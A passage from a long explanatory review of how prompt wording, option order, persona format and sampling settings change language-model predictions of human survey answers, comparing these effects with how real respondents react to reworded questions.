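# How Prompt Wording Changes Language-Model Predictions of Human Behaviour, and What This Means for Simulated People

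## How a language model is used to predict people

Researchers and companies ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how a person would answer a survey question, choose between products or react to a robot. They use the output in place of data from people, or to decide which data from people are worth collecting. A simulated person is a model prompted to answer or act as a human would, and a simulated sample is a group of simulated people. The prompt is the full text the model receives: the instructions, a description of the person (the persona), a description of the situation, the question and the answer options. Changing how the prompt is written can change the prediction.

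Helm and Priebe (2026) simulated a shopping survey in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*. They gave ten language models descriptions of invented shoppers by age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. Each prompt also contained a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and asked whether the shopper would want the product too, yes or no. They wrote the remark in fifty ways, including "I'm looking to purchase some new trainers", then split these paraphrases into two halves and compared the halves as if they advertised different products. Because the product was the same, the sign test, a standard test for paired data, should have found a difference about 5 percent of the time. With fifty shoppers, it found one in roughly 50 to 70 percent of trials for most of the models. With ten shoppers, the rate was lower, usually under a third. A given phrasing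 tends to push many personas in the same direction, but the test treats each shopper as independent evidence, so a larger simulated sample makes the false result look more certain.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

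Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, predict a person's answer by giving each option a label one token long, such as a letter or a number on a scale, and reading the model's probability for each label. One-token labels matter because the probability of a longer answer is the product of several token probabilities, so long answers would get lower probabilities than short ones for reasons unrelated to the person. Fewer than 3 percent of completions fell outside the listed options, and Zhang and Soh counted those as errors.

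When a service hides these probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by submitting the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Helm and Priebe submitted every combination of shopper and phrasing to each model 20 times. A researcher can also ask the model to write out the probabilities. In *FlockVote*, a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each simulated voter give a probability of voting for Trump, for Harris, or for neither. These figures are generated text and need not match the token probabilities inside the model, but they can still be useful. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared single answers with written distributions on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. The written distributions came much closer to the spread of human answers.

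Temperature is a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even before the software draws an option. If an option has probability p at temperature 1, the software draws it at temperature T with probability proportional to p^(1/T). For example, three options with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100 percent.

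A low temperature therefore makes a simulation look more certain than the model's own probabilities warrant. It can also magnify the effect of a change in wording. Suppose a paraphrase lowers the probability of a yes from 51 to 49 percent. At temperature 1, that changes about two answers in a hundred, but at temperature zero it turns every yes into a no. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee repeatable output, according to earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite. Some models that reason before answering let users set the reasoning effort instead of the temperature. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, varied reasoning effort for four models and temperature, from 0 to 1.5, for five others.

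### A definition of wording sensitivity

Zhang and Soh state the prediction task in a form that applies to surveys as well as robots. Let z be a person's response, which may be an answer, an action or a state of mind such as trust. Let s be the situation, taken here to include who the person is, and let h be what has happened so far. The researcher wants to know p(z | s, h), the probability of response z given that situation and history. A language model takes only text, so the researcher turns s and h into a prompt x = f(s, h) and obtains p(z | x) from the model, hoping it is close to p(z | s, h).

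However, many texts describe the same s and h, and f picks one from the set of all such texts, X(s, h). Wording sensitivity is the variation in p(z | x) as x ranges over X(s, h). A model with no wording sensitivity would give p(z | x) = p(z | x′) for every x and x′ in X(s, h).

A model can be insensitive to wording and still be wrong, for example if it predicts "neither agree nor disagree" for everybody. But p(z | s, h) does not depend on the text x, so if two texts for the same s and h yield different predictions, at least one prediction is wrong.

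Deciding which texts belong to the set is the hard part in practice. Helm and Priebe leave this to whoever runs the survey, and one of their own fifty paraphrases mentions running shoes, a narrower category than sneakers. Personas raise the same difficulty. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes nine common ways of writing one. Some name the trait outright ("a Hispanic woman"), some use a labelled form ("a person of gender female"), and some give only a name ("Ms. Garcia"). The name hints at ethnicity without stating it, so a different prediction may reflect different information rather than different wording. Adding a fact is a clearer case. When Zhou and colleagues added religion to their voters' profiles, the predicted Republican share in Pennsylvania rose from 39.0 to 40.8 percent, but the addition changed s, so the rise is not evidence of wording sensitivity.

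People, like models, may answer a survey question differently when an interviewer rewords it. Anyone predicting answers to one exact question should therefore treat its wording as part of s, and vary only the text that respondents never saw, such as the instructions to the model or the layout of the persona.

### Measuring the gap between two wordings

Many studies measure how far apart two predictions are with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability mass moved times distance moved that turns one distribution of answers into the other. In an invented example, a model predicts how 45-year-old nurses would respond to the statement "Buses should be free". Wording A begins "You are a 45-year-old nurse" and wording B begins "Think of a nurse aged 45".

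| Answer | Wording A | Wording B | Running total, A | Running total, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Disagree | 20% | 10% | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| Agree | 30% | 40% | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Strongly agree | 10% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Turning A into B means moving 5 percent of the answers across the border between the first and second options, 15 percent across the second border, 25 percent across the third and 15 percent across the fourth. These add up to 60 percentage points, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.60, which means the average answer moves 0.6 of a step along the scale. The formula is W = Σ |F_A(k) − F_B(k)|, summed over the options k, where F(k) is the total share of answers up to and including option k.

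The predicted answers all shift in the same direction here, so the distance equals the difference between the two averages, 3.1 and 3.7. The two measures can differ when answers shift in both directions. If the predicted answers are all in the middle of the scale under one wording and split evenly between the two ends under another, the averages are equal but the distance is 2.

If real nurses split 10, 15, 25, 35 and 15 percent, wording A is 0.20 away from them and wording B is 0.40 away. Whatever the human answers are, the two distances must add up to at least 0.60, the gap between the wordings, so at least one wording must be off by 0.30 or more. We can therefore use the gap between two wordings to calculate a minimum error for at least one of them before anyone has collected human data.

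Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, simulated 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. On a five-point question about whether vaccines are safe, the distance between the simulated and real answers was 0.38 to 0.67 for three language models, compared with 0.16 for a simple statistical model with the same information about each respondent. Zhang and Soh report a variant, the 2-Wasserstein distance, which gives extra weight to long moves, so their figures are on a different scale.

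### Runs, wordings and models

Two predictions can differ even when the prompt wording is the same. The software samples at random, so the same prompt can give different results from run to run. Switching to another model, or to a new version of the same one, replaces the function p(z | x).

Chen and colleagues measured both sampling noise and the effect of wording on two models from Anthropic. Between two runs of the same prompt, 1.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions changed, as did 2.6 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Rewriting the persona from a bulleted list into a sentence with the same facts changed about 9 percent of predictions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 9.8 percent for Sonnet and 10.8 percent for Haiku. A reworded prompt is also a new run, so sampling noise accounts for some of these changes, but only a small part for these models.

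Other models' answers vary more between runs of the same prompt. Huang and Lee ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0.2 and computed Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on the vaccine-safety question. With a model like that, researchers who run each wording only once cannot tell a wording effect from chance. Huang and Lee used the most common of the ten answers for every respondent.

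Wording effects can also add up across a whole sample. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) evaluated 18 models on US policy questions in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*. Changing only the order of the facts about respondents could move the overall estimate of public opinion by ten percentage points or more.

The choice of model can reverse a result. In Huang and Lee's sample, 70 percent of people agreed that vaccines are safe and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted agreement for every respondent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same prompt, predicted disagreement for 34 percent. Helm and Priebe found that two models of equal size, from the Mistral and Qwen families, preferred different products when choosing between sneakers and boots. To attribute a change to wording, a researcher therefore has to use the same model version throughout and know how much its answers vary when the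 prompt stays the same.

### What a simulation can get right

Whether any of this variation does harm depends on the simulation's purpose. A researcher may care about how closely predictions match the answers of the particular people simulated (individual agreement), or how closely the spread of simulated answers matches the spread of real ones (distributional fit). A researcher may also care about effects and relationships, such as whether a message changes minds or whether older people are more trusting.

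A simulation that predicted every individual's answer correctly would also meet the other aims, but no realistic simulation does this, and an imperfect one can meet one aim while missing another. Shuffling a survey's real answers among its respondents keeps the distribution exactly right but loses the match to individuals. Conversely, if 70 percent of a group agree with a statement, predicting "agree" for every member is the best available guess for each person and is right 70 percent of the time, but it produces a simulated group with no dissent.

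Chen and colleagues tested how well four models predicted individual answers, the overall distribution of answers, and the relationships between variables. For individual answers, they compared the models with a lookup table built from real survey data, which returns the usual answer of people with the same demographic profile. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data, the models scored 14 to 22 percentage points below the table when they gave single answers. The models matched the overall distribution much better, at least when they wrote out probabilities. They reproduced relationships between variables poorly. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of it in the simulated answers.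 A study that checked only the overall distribution would miss this error.

A model can also misrepresent how a person's answers relate to each other without the error showing in the totals for each question. If half of a population says yes to two questions and the other half says no to both, each question splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered each question by tossing a coin. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) therefore treats each respondent as a set of 100 answers and compares whole sets as well as answers to single questions.

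Language models have done better at predicting experimental effects. Cummins cites work in which GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Its estimates of 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did, though its estimates tended to be too large. A model can predict treatment effects well and still predict individuals poorly, because errors that are the same in both arms of an experiment cancel out.

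### Who uses simulated people, and why

The idea of a simulated sample took hold in 2023. In *Out of One, Many*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories that matched the demographic data of real survey participants, and called the result a "silicon sample". *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the outputs closely mirrored how beliefs, attitudes and social background combine in Americans' answers about politics. Cummins has since re-examined one of the Argyle team's studies under other configurations (complete sets of choices for model, settings, persona, wording and layout). Also in 2023, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai simulated the participants of classic experiments. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that these included Milgram's study of obedience and the ultimatum game, in which one player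 proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other may refuse.

Much of the appeal of simulating people with a language model is the lower cost. Gligorić puts the cost of a four-week survey at about $20,000 in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, and suggests using simulated respondents to test questions before running a survey. Language models can also help robots plan around people. Such a robot needs a human model, a component that predicts what people will think or do, and training one usually takes large amounts of interaction data. Zhang and Soh used a language model as the human model, including in an experiment on over-trust, where people rely on a robot for a task that it cannot do safely.

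By 2025 and 2026, companies were selling simulated respondents. Cummins names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among those that market them to supplement or replace human panels. The consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive developed a method in which the model replies in free text and software matches the reply to points on a rating scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in 57 surveys about personal-care products, this method reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90 percent of the reliability that people show when asked again. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and expresses the value of their predictions as a number of real respondents. The polling company Gallup is studying simulated people built from the answers of real ones, but still considers surveys of actual people the most appropriate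 method for official statistics and national estimates.

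## Experiments that reword survey questions, and how people compare

People's answers also depend on how a survey asks its questions. In September 1997, Gallup asked half of its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. The other half got the questions in the opposite order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that 50 percent of respondents called Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57 percent did when asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68 percent when his question came first and 60 percent when it came second.

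A model's answers should change when people's do, in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a good simulation of this poll would also change with the question order. Suppose a change to the questionnaire shifts the share of people who say yes by Δ_h percentage points, and the share of simulated people who say yes by Δ_m. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a company-funded set of tests for simulated samples, measures the error as Δ_m − Δ_h. If a typo doesn't affect people's answers, Δ_h is zero and any shift in the simulated answers is an error. Moving the Gore question from first to second place gives a Δ_h of −8, so a model that does not react is off by 8 points, and a model that moves 8 points the other way is off by 16.

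### Changes that move people and typos that do not

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that later studies extended. It pairs opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel with altered versions, making 2,578 pairs. In some pairs, the altered version has one of five changes that survey researchers had already shown to shift people's answers. In the others, it has one of three kinds of spelling error that people can read without trouble, such as "pvarite citziens" for "private citizens".

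Nine models from 2023 each answered both forms of every question, 50 times per form, at temperature 1. Six were versions of Llama 2, with a base and a chat version at each of three sizes. The base versions only continue text, while the chat versions had further training on human ratings. The other three models were Solar, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2, and two versions of GPT-3.5.

For a leading question, the shift is the share of "yes" answers to the new form minus the share of answers to the original that chose the same view. If 20 of 50 answers to the original were "more united" and 27 of 50 answers to the leading form were "yes", the shift would be 14 percentage points. Tjuatja and colleagues averaged the shifts over all question pairs with the same kind of rewording and tested whether the average differed from zero. The table shows how many of the nine models shifted significantly in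 the same direction as people, and how many in the opposite direction.

| Change | Example | What people tend to do | With people | Against people | No reliable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wording | "More united" or "more divided" since the pandemic becomes "Wouldn't you agree" that the US is more united? | Agree with the statement | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Allow" becomes "forbid" | Voting as a privilege with limits becomes voting as a right that nobody should forbid | Refuse to allow a thing more readily than they forbid it | 1 | 3 | 5 |
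| Reversed options | "Essential" moves from the top of the list to the bottom | Favour the top of a written list | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Added "don't know" | How many neighbours share your politics, with and without "don't know" | Choose the middle option less often | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle option added or removed | Size of the military, with and without "Kept about as is" | Stay near the midpoint when the middle option is missing | 6 | 1 | 2 |

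No model matched people on all five changes. Llama 2 70B and Solar came closest, with four each. On "allow" and "forbid", Llama 2 70B moved 42 points in the wrong direction, and the two smaller base versions of Llama 2 moved 55 and 60. That set was the smallest, with 40 pairs, and some of its rewrites may have altered the meaning, since the voting example changes more than one verb.

All nine models also changed their answers in response to at least one kind of spelling error. Leading wording raised agreement in GPT-3.5 Turbo by 5.5 points, which resembles the human tendency to agree, but scrambling letters in the same questions shifted its answers by 19 to 29 points. The typos therefore serve as a control. If a typo changes a model's answers more than leading wording does, the effect of the leading wording is poor evidence that the model behaves like a person.

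Training on human ratings made models' reactions less like people's in some respects. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to most changes that shift people's answers, and more to spelling errors. Spelling errors shifted the answers of both versions in 27 comparisons, and the chat version's answers shifted further in 21 of them. Models that closely matched the spread of real opinions did not necessarily react to rewording as people do. The two GPT-3.5 models matched Pew's respondents almost equally well but reacted to the changes very differently.

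Tjuatja and colleagues took the direction of each human effect from earlier studies rather than giving their altered questions to people, so their results do not show whether a model's shift was the right size. Their prompts also did not give the models a persona.

### Paraphrases and reversed scales

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, extended the design to 62 questions from the World Values Survey and nine models from 2024. They tested typos, synonyms, full paraphrases, reversed answer options, and a paraphrase combined with reversed options. A language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked them by hand. Each question had 12 versions, and each version was repeated 25 times, which produced 18,600 interviews per model and 167,400 in total. These prompts had no persona either.

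Their main measure is the share of questions for which the 25 answers to the changed version had exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original. In most models, paraphrasing the question changed more distributions than replacing five words with synonyms. Reversing the options changed more than removing "don't know". Combining paraphrase and reversal changed the most in every model except Phi-3.5-mini, so a researcher who tests one change at a time can underestimate how much the answers may change. Questions with ten answer options were also less stable than questions with four in nearly all the models.

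The larger models' answers were more stable. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often kept identical distributions for more than half of the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so for fewer than 5 percent on average. However, a model whose answers vary from run to run will often fail this test even when the prompt stays the same. If a model says yes half the time, two batches of 25 answers will contain the same number of yeses only about 11 percent of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that the smaller models varied more between repeats, so part of the gap between large and small models comes from run-to-run variation rather than sensitivity to wording.

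The effect of reversing the options is too large to be due to chance. All nine models favoured whichever option came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first. Survey researchers find that people tend to favour the last option when they hear the options read aloud, and the first when they read them. The models received the options as text, but their answers were more like those of people who hear them. A later version of the study, cited by Kang, covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews and reports the same tendency in almost all the models.

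### First option, last option or letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers, and models tended to choose the option labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order to cancel this bias, the answers were split almost evenly across the options, whatever the size of the model. This undermines the common practice of inferring which social group a model represents from whose answers it matches, because a model that answers almost at random will appear to represent whichever group's real answers are closest to an even split.

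An answer option's letter and position usually change together, so a preference for A can look like a preference for the first option. *GYROval* (2026) reviews experiments that separate the two, including one that found the letter mattered more. On a balanced set of 1,000 questions, LLaMA-30B, from 2023, chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, 32.3 percent of the time. The review concludes that researchers agree on the size of the problem but not on the direction of the bias, which differs between models.

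The direction of an order effect can even differ within one model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether six models keep to a verdict when a user questions it, and varied the order of the options. Most order effects were small, but GPT-5-mini (2025) moved up to 23 points towards the last option in yes/no questions, and about 16 points towards the first when it had to restate its verdict in an open format. A correction that reduces the bias in one question format could therefore increase it in another.

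Recent large models still show some order bias. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave policy scenarios to Claude, Gemini and GPT models and randomised the order of the answers. On the two-option questions about arms control, GPT chose the second option 62 percent of the time and Claude 55 percent, while Gemini split almost evenly between the two. On the two-option questions about acquiring nuclear weapons, all three models split evenly. These models were not simulating people, but the results show that finding no order bias on one topic does not rule it out on another.

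The bias also remains when the model is given a persona. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for people simulated by Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale. That is larger than many of the differences between social groups that such simulations are meant to measure.

### The same changes given to people and models

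*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) directly compares how people and models react to the same changes in instructions. The tasks were to rate how offensive a short text was or to name the emotion it expressed. Ten people judged each text under each version of the instructions, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Five models from 2023 and 2024 judged each text 100 times per version. Li and colleagues measured how far each version moved the answers from those under the basic instructions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

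The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people are more sensitive. Ten people differ by chance far more than 100 runs of a model do, and the human figure was high even for trivial changes. A better sign of sensitivity is how much the figure rises when the change is serious. For offensiveness, the human figures ranged only from 0.29 to 0.35, while the models' figures ranged from 0.03 to 0.57, so the models reacted much more strongly to some changes than to others.

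Changing the answer labels affected both people's and models' answers. When the researchers replaced the names of the emotions with near-synonyms, the human figure was 0.44, compared with around 0.3 for most other changes, and the models' figures were between 0.35 and 0.48. Changing the number or intensity of the offensiveness labels also shifted both groups' answers, as did adding definitions or asking for a confidence score in that task. These changes are more than paraphrases, since a different set of labels offers different answers, so a model that simulates people should shift as they do.

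People and models differed in other cases. An instruction to be careful significantly shifted people's emotion labels but barely changed the models' answers. Reversing the labels had a large effect on Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model (0.48 for offensiveness). People's answers changed less, but reversed labels still shifted their offensiveness ratings, and a typo in a label shifted their emotion labels, both by small but statistically significant amounts. The statistical test treats all answers as independent, although each person judged 20 texts, so it may overstate how certain these human effects are.

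Chidichimo and colleagues provide the best direct comparison between people and recent models on paraphrased survey questions. They used yes/no questions about values, such as those on contested political topics, and rewordings that kept the meaning. People gave the same answer to both versions about 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, and 100 percent for the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

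Those eight models showed no sensitivity to wording on this test, which makes them too consistent as simulated people. People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In another dataset, people who saw the same personality item twice gave the same answer only 73 percent of the time, so some of the 15 percent who switched between paraphrases would probably have switched anyway. Random switching may cancel out in a sample's average, but a researcher using these models to study how reliably people answer would get the wrong result.

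Models both underestimated and overestimated the effect of option order. When the 2024 American National Election Studies reversed the options in a question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing one end of the scale fell by 4.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell by only 0.3 points, and Llama 4 Scout's did not change. The share in Mistral Small, a 2026 model, fell by 10.6 points. That drop was 6.2 points too large, a bigger error than if the share had not changed.

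Kang tried a more demanding comparison. In human surveys, the order of two yes/no questions can change the answers to each, but the share of people who answer the two questions differently stays nearly constant:

P(answers differ | A asked first) ≈ P(answers differ | B asked first)

In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two shares were nearly equal, at 22.1 and 22.5 percent, and earlier researchers found the same regularity across 72 datasets. Kang tested whether Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, reproduces it. The test failed because the model put nearly all its probability on one answer for 17 of 18 question pairs without a persona and 7 of 8 with one. Such a model's answer either stays the same or flips completely, so it cannot show a seven-point shift like the one in Clinton's rating. Swapping the option labels was also enough to change several of the results.

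### Rewordings that change the meaning

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when a small change of wording alters the meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 descriptions of moral and immoral acts from earlier studies and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter. In the final sample, 374 people in the US rated either the original or the altered acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. Both people and models were told that surprising words were not errors.

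| Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

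The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original acts, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered acts. Testing the original acts alone would have suggested that the models reproduce moral judgement almost perfectly. The alterations moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini (2024), 0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B (2024). The fourth model, Centaur (2025), is Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its ratings moved by 1.25 points, only slightly more than those of Llama 3.1 70B without that training.

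Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. The shaving example shows why the typo test should be paired with a test in which a changed letter alters the meaning. A model that treats every unexpected letter as a typo will give stable answers in the first test but wrong answers in the second.

The evidence for this explanation is stronger for the two GPT models than for Llama and Centaur. In one test, the researchers checked whether a model's ratings of the original and altered acts were more alike than people's were. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant for the GPT models but not for the other two. However, a second test, which compared regression lines, found that Llama and Centaur reacted differently from people. The researchers designed the acts to separate wording from meaning, and some are very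 odd, so the size of the failure may be different for ordinary survey questions. The failure still shows that a model's agreement with people on familiar questions is weak evidence that it will agree with them on new ones.

### Size, reasoning and newer training

Larger models were usually more stable. Rupprecht and colleagues found this, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest average shifts in all four text-judging tasks that Li and colleagues gave to models. But larger models did not reliably react more like humans. Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend across the three sizes of Llama 2, and two of the smaller models that Li and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B, generally came closest to the human answers.

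The perfect paraphrase scores that Chidichimo and colleagues report are the clearest sign of improvement among recent models. But their questions were yes/no and came without a persona, and the models may have strongly favoured one answer to each. On survey questions with personas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still changed some predictions when Chen and colleagues reversed the options or rewrote the persona.

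Paraphrasing can also change a finding. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether five models answer a political questionnaire differently in Spanish and English. With the official wording, only Mistral Large scored reliably lower on the economic scale in Spanish than in English, but with a paraphrased questionnaire, four of the five models did. The wording therefore determined whether the difference looked specific to one model or general.

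Newer models do not reliably show the human tendency to agree, either. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) added "right?" to questions put to 106 models. When the question named both possible answers, agreement fell by 1.4 points on average, falling significantly in 14 models and rising significantly in 12. Under another wording, agreement fell by 17 points and did not rise significantly in any model. Later releases resisted the leading question slightly more under one wording, but this trend depended heavily on the GPT family. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no.

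There is less evidence on reasoning, partly because Chidichimo and colleagues switched it off in the models that allowed this and set it to low in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asking a model to reason step by step did not remove option-order bias in the work that *GYROval* reviews, and the yes and no biases just described also appear in reasoning models. Reasoning did help with a simpler problem in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). In three small open models, it reduced the number of open-ended survey answers that did not fit the question, for example from 116 to 44 out of 3,160 in Mistral 7B. This makes the data cleaner but doesn't show whether the remaining answers would change if the questions were paraphrased.

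Reversing the option labels still changed the predictions of two models trained on survey data, although such training seems a more direct remedy because it lets a model learn from how people answered. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) tested both models on 256 respondents to the European Social Survey. The reversal moved the predicted distributions by an average divergence of 0.123 in the model that had learned to answer one question at a time and 0.112 in the one that had learned to complete whole questionnaires.

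## Experiments that change how the person or situation is described

Survey respondents never see the persona or the instructions given to the model, so there is no human reaction to compare with when these are reworded. If the model's predictions change, this shows sensitivity to wording only if the facts stayed the same. "You are a 45-year-old nurse" and "Age: 45. Occupation: nurse" differ only in form, but adding the nurse's political party gives the model information it should use. Some experiments change both form and facts, for example by replacing an exact income with an income bracket, which makes their results harder to interpret.

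### Adding a persona

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona improves predictions. They took 31 questions and about 2,600 US respondents from the World Values Survey, which gave more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Two small open models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-4B, answered each question with and without a persona of up to eight traits: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

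Adding the persona made almost no difference to accuracy overall. Llama 2 13B matched the respondent's answer 37.0 percent of the time without a persona and 36.6 percent with one. Qwen3-4B went from 39.1 to 39.8 percent. Random guessing would score 27.3 percent. Neither model's change was statistically significant, even on a second measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Only a handful of the comparisons within social groups reached significance, although the paper's abstract describes significant harm in many cases.

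Adding a persona barely changed the results on most questions but changed them a lot on a few. For example, both models gave more exact matches with a persona on the question about confidence in the United Nations. The largest shifts tended to occur in the smallest groups. Qwen3-4B's match rate rose from 33.6 to 39.5 percent among farm owners, but there were only four of them, too few to support a conclusion, and each prompt ran only once. Taday Morocho and colleagues also tested only one level of demographic detail, whereas Cummins varied it across 252 configurations.

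### The same person in another format

A persona's format should matter less than its content. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compares three formats for assigning a persona. The direct format is "You are a Hispanic woman", and the third-person format is "Think of a Hispanic woman". In the interview format, an interviewer asks about race and gender and the simulated person answers. Five open models answered 100 Pew survey questions as members of eight groups defined by race and gender.

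The interview format helped slightly. In OLMo-2-7B, the model whose answers were closest to people's, the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.14 with the direct and third-person formats and 0.12 with the interview format. Random answers would have had a distance of 0.25. The interview format's gain appeared when the persona stated race and gender outright, but not when it gave only a title and surname.

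The choice of model mattered more. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B matched people's answers less closely than random answers did. In 88 percent of cases, Llama put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on a single option. It was good at identifying the majority view but poor at matching how people's answers were distributed.

Format had clearer effects on free text. The researchers asked the models to describe themselves as each persona, then counted the words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for white or male personas. "Resilience" was typical of the descriptions of Black women and men, and "heritage" of those of several non-white groups. Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. Rephrasing the prompt within a format did not significantly change how unevenly these words were spread across groups. Every prompt was in English,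 but up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other groups. Names and the interview format nearly eliminated this in most models.

The direct and interview formats can state the same facts, but a name may convey different ones. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe French people, such as a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. Names may therefore produce fewer stereotypes partly because models infer less about the person from them, or infer a different identity from the one intended.

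*Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (Harada, 2026) described the same invented people in short narratives and in lists of labels and values. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose what each person would do about an illness, from resting at home to calling an ambulance. Even at temperature zero, the two versions led to different actions about 80 percent of the time.

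Much of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of format. The most common answer to a given prompt made up only 53 to 57 percent of its runs on average, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree at least 43 percent of the time. In the examples Harada prints, the narrative and the list also contain different facts. The narrative mentions that the person tends to hesitate unless the situation feels serious, while the list gives medium anxiety and medium trust in healthcare. The 80 percent figure therefore combines run-to-run variation, different information and wording sensitivity. The experiment had no human data, so it cannot show which version was closer to how people behave.

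### Moving political party to the front

Huang and Lee kept the facts nearly constant and compared each prediction with a real person's answer. Their personas gave the sex, age, education, family income, religion and party identification of the 340 General Social Survey respondents. Their three models answered the question about vaccine safety and another about how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure that COVID-19 vaccines were safe. The options for the latter were a great deal, only some, or hardly any.

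Each question had six prompts, one for each combination of style (casual or formal) and position of party identification (first, middle or last). The casual style addressed the model as the respondent and described the person in sentences ("You are a 45 years old male"). The formal style presented a survey record with labelled fields and asked for the respondent's answer. The basic prompt was casual and put party identification last.

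The measure of individual agreement was weighted kappa. It equals 1 when every prediction is right and 0 when the predictions do no better than they would if shuffled randomly among the respondents. Large misses count more than near misses.

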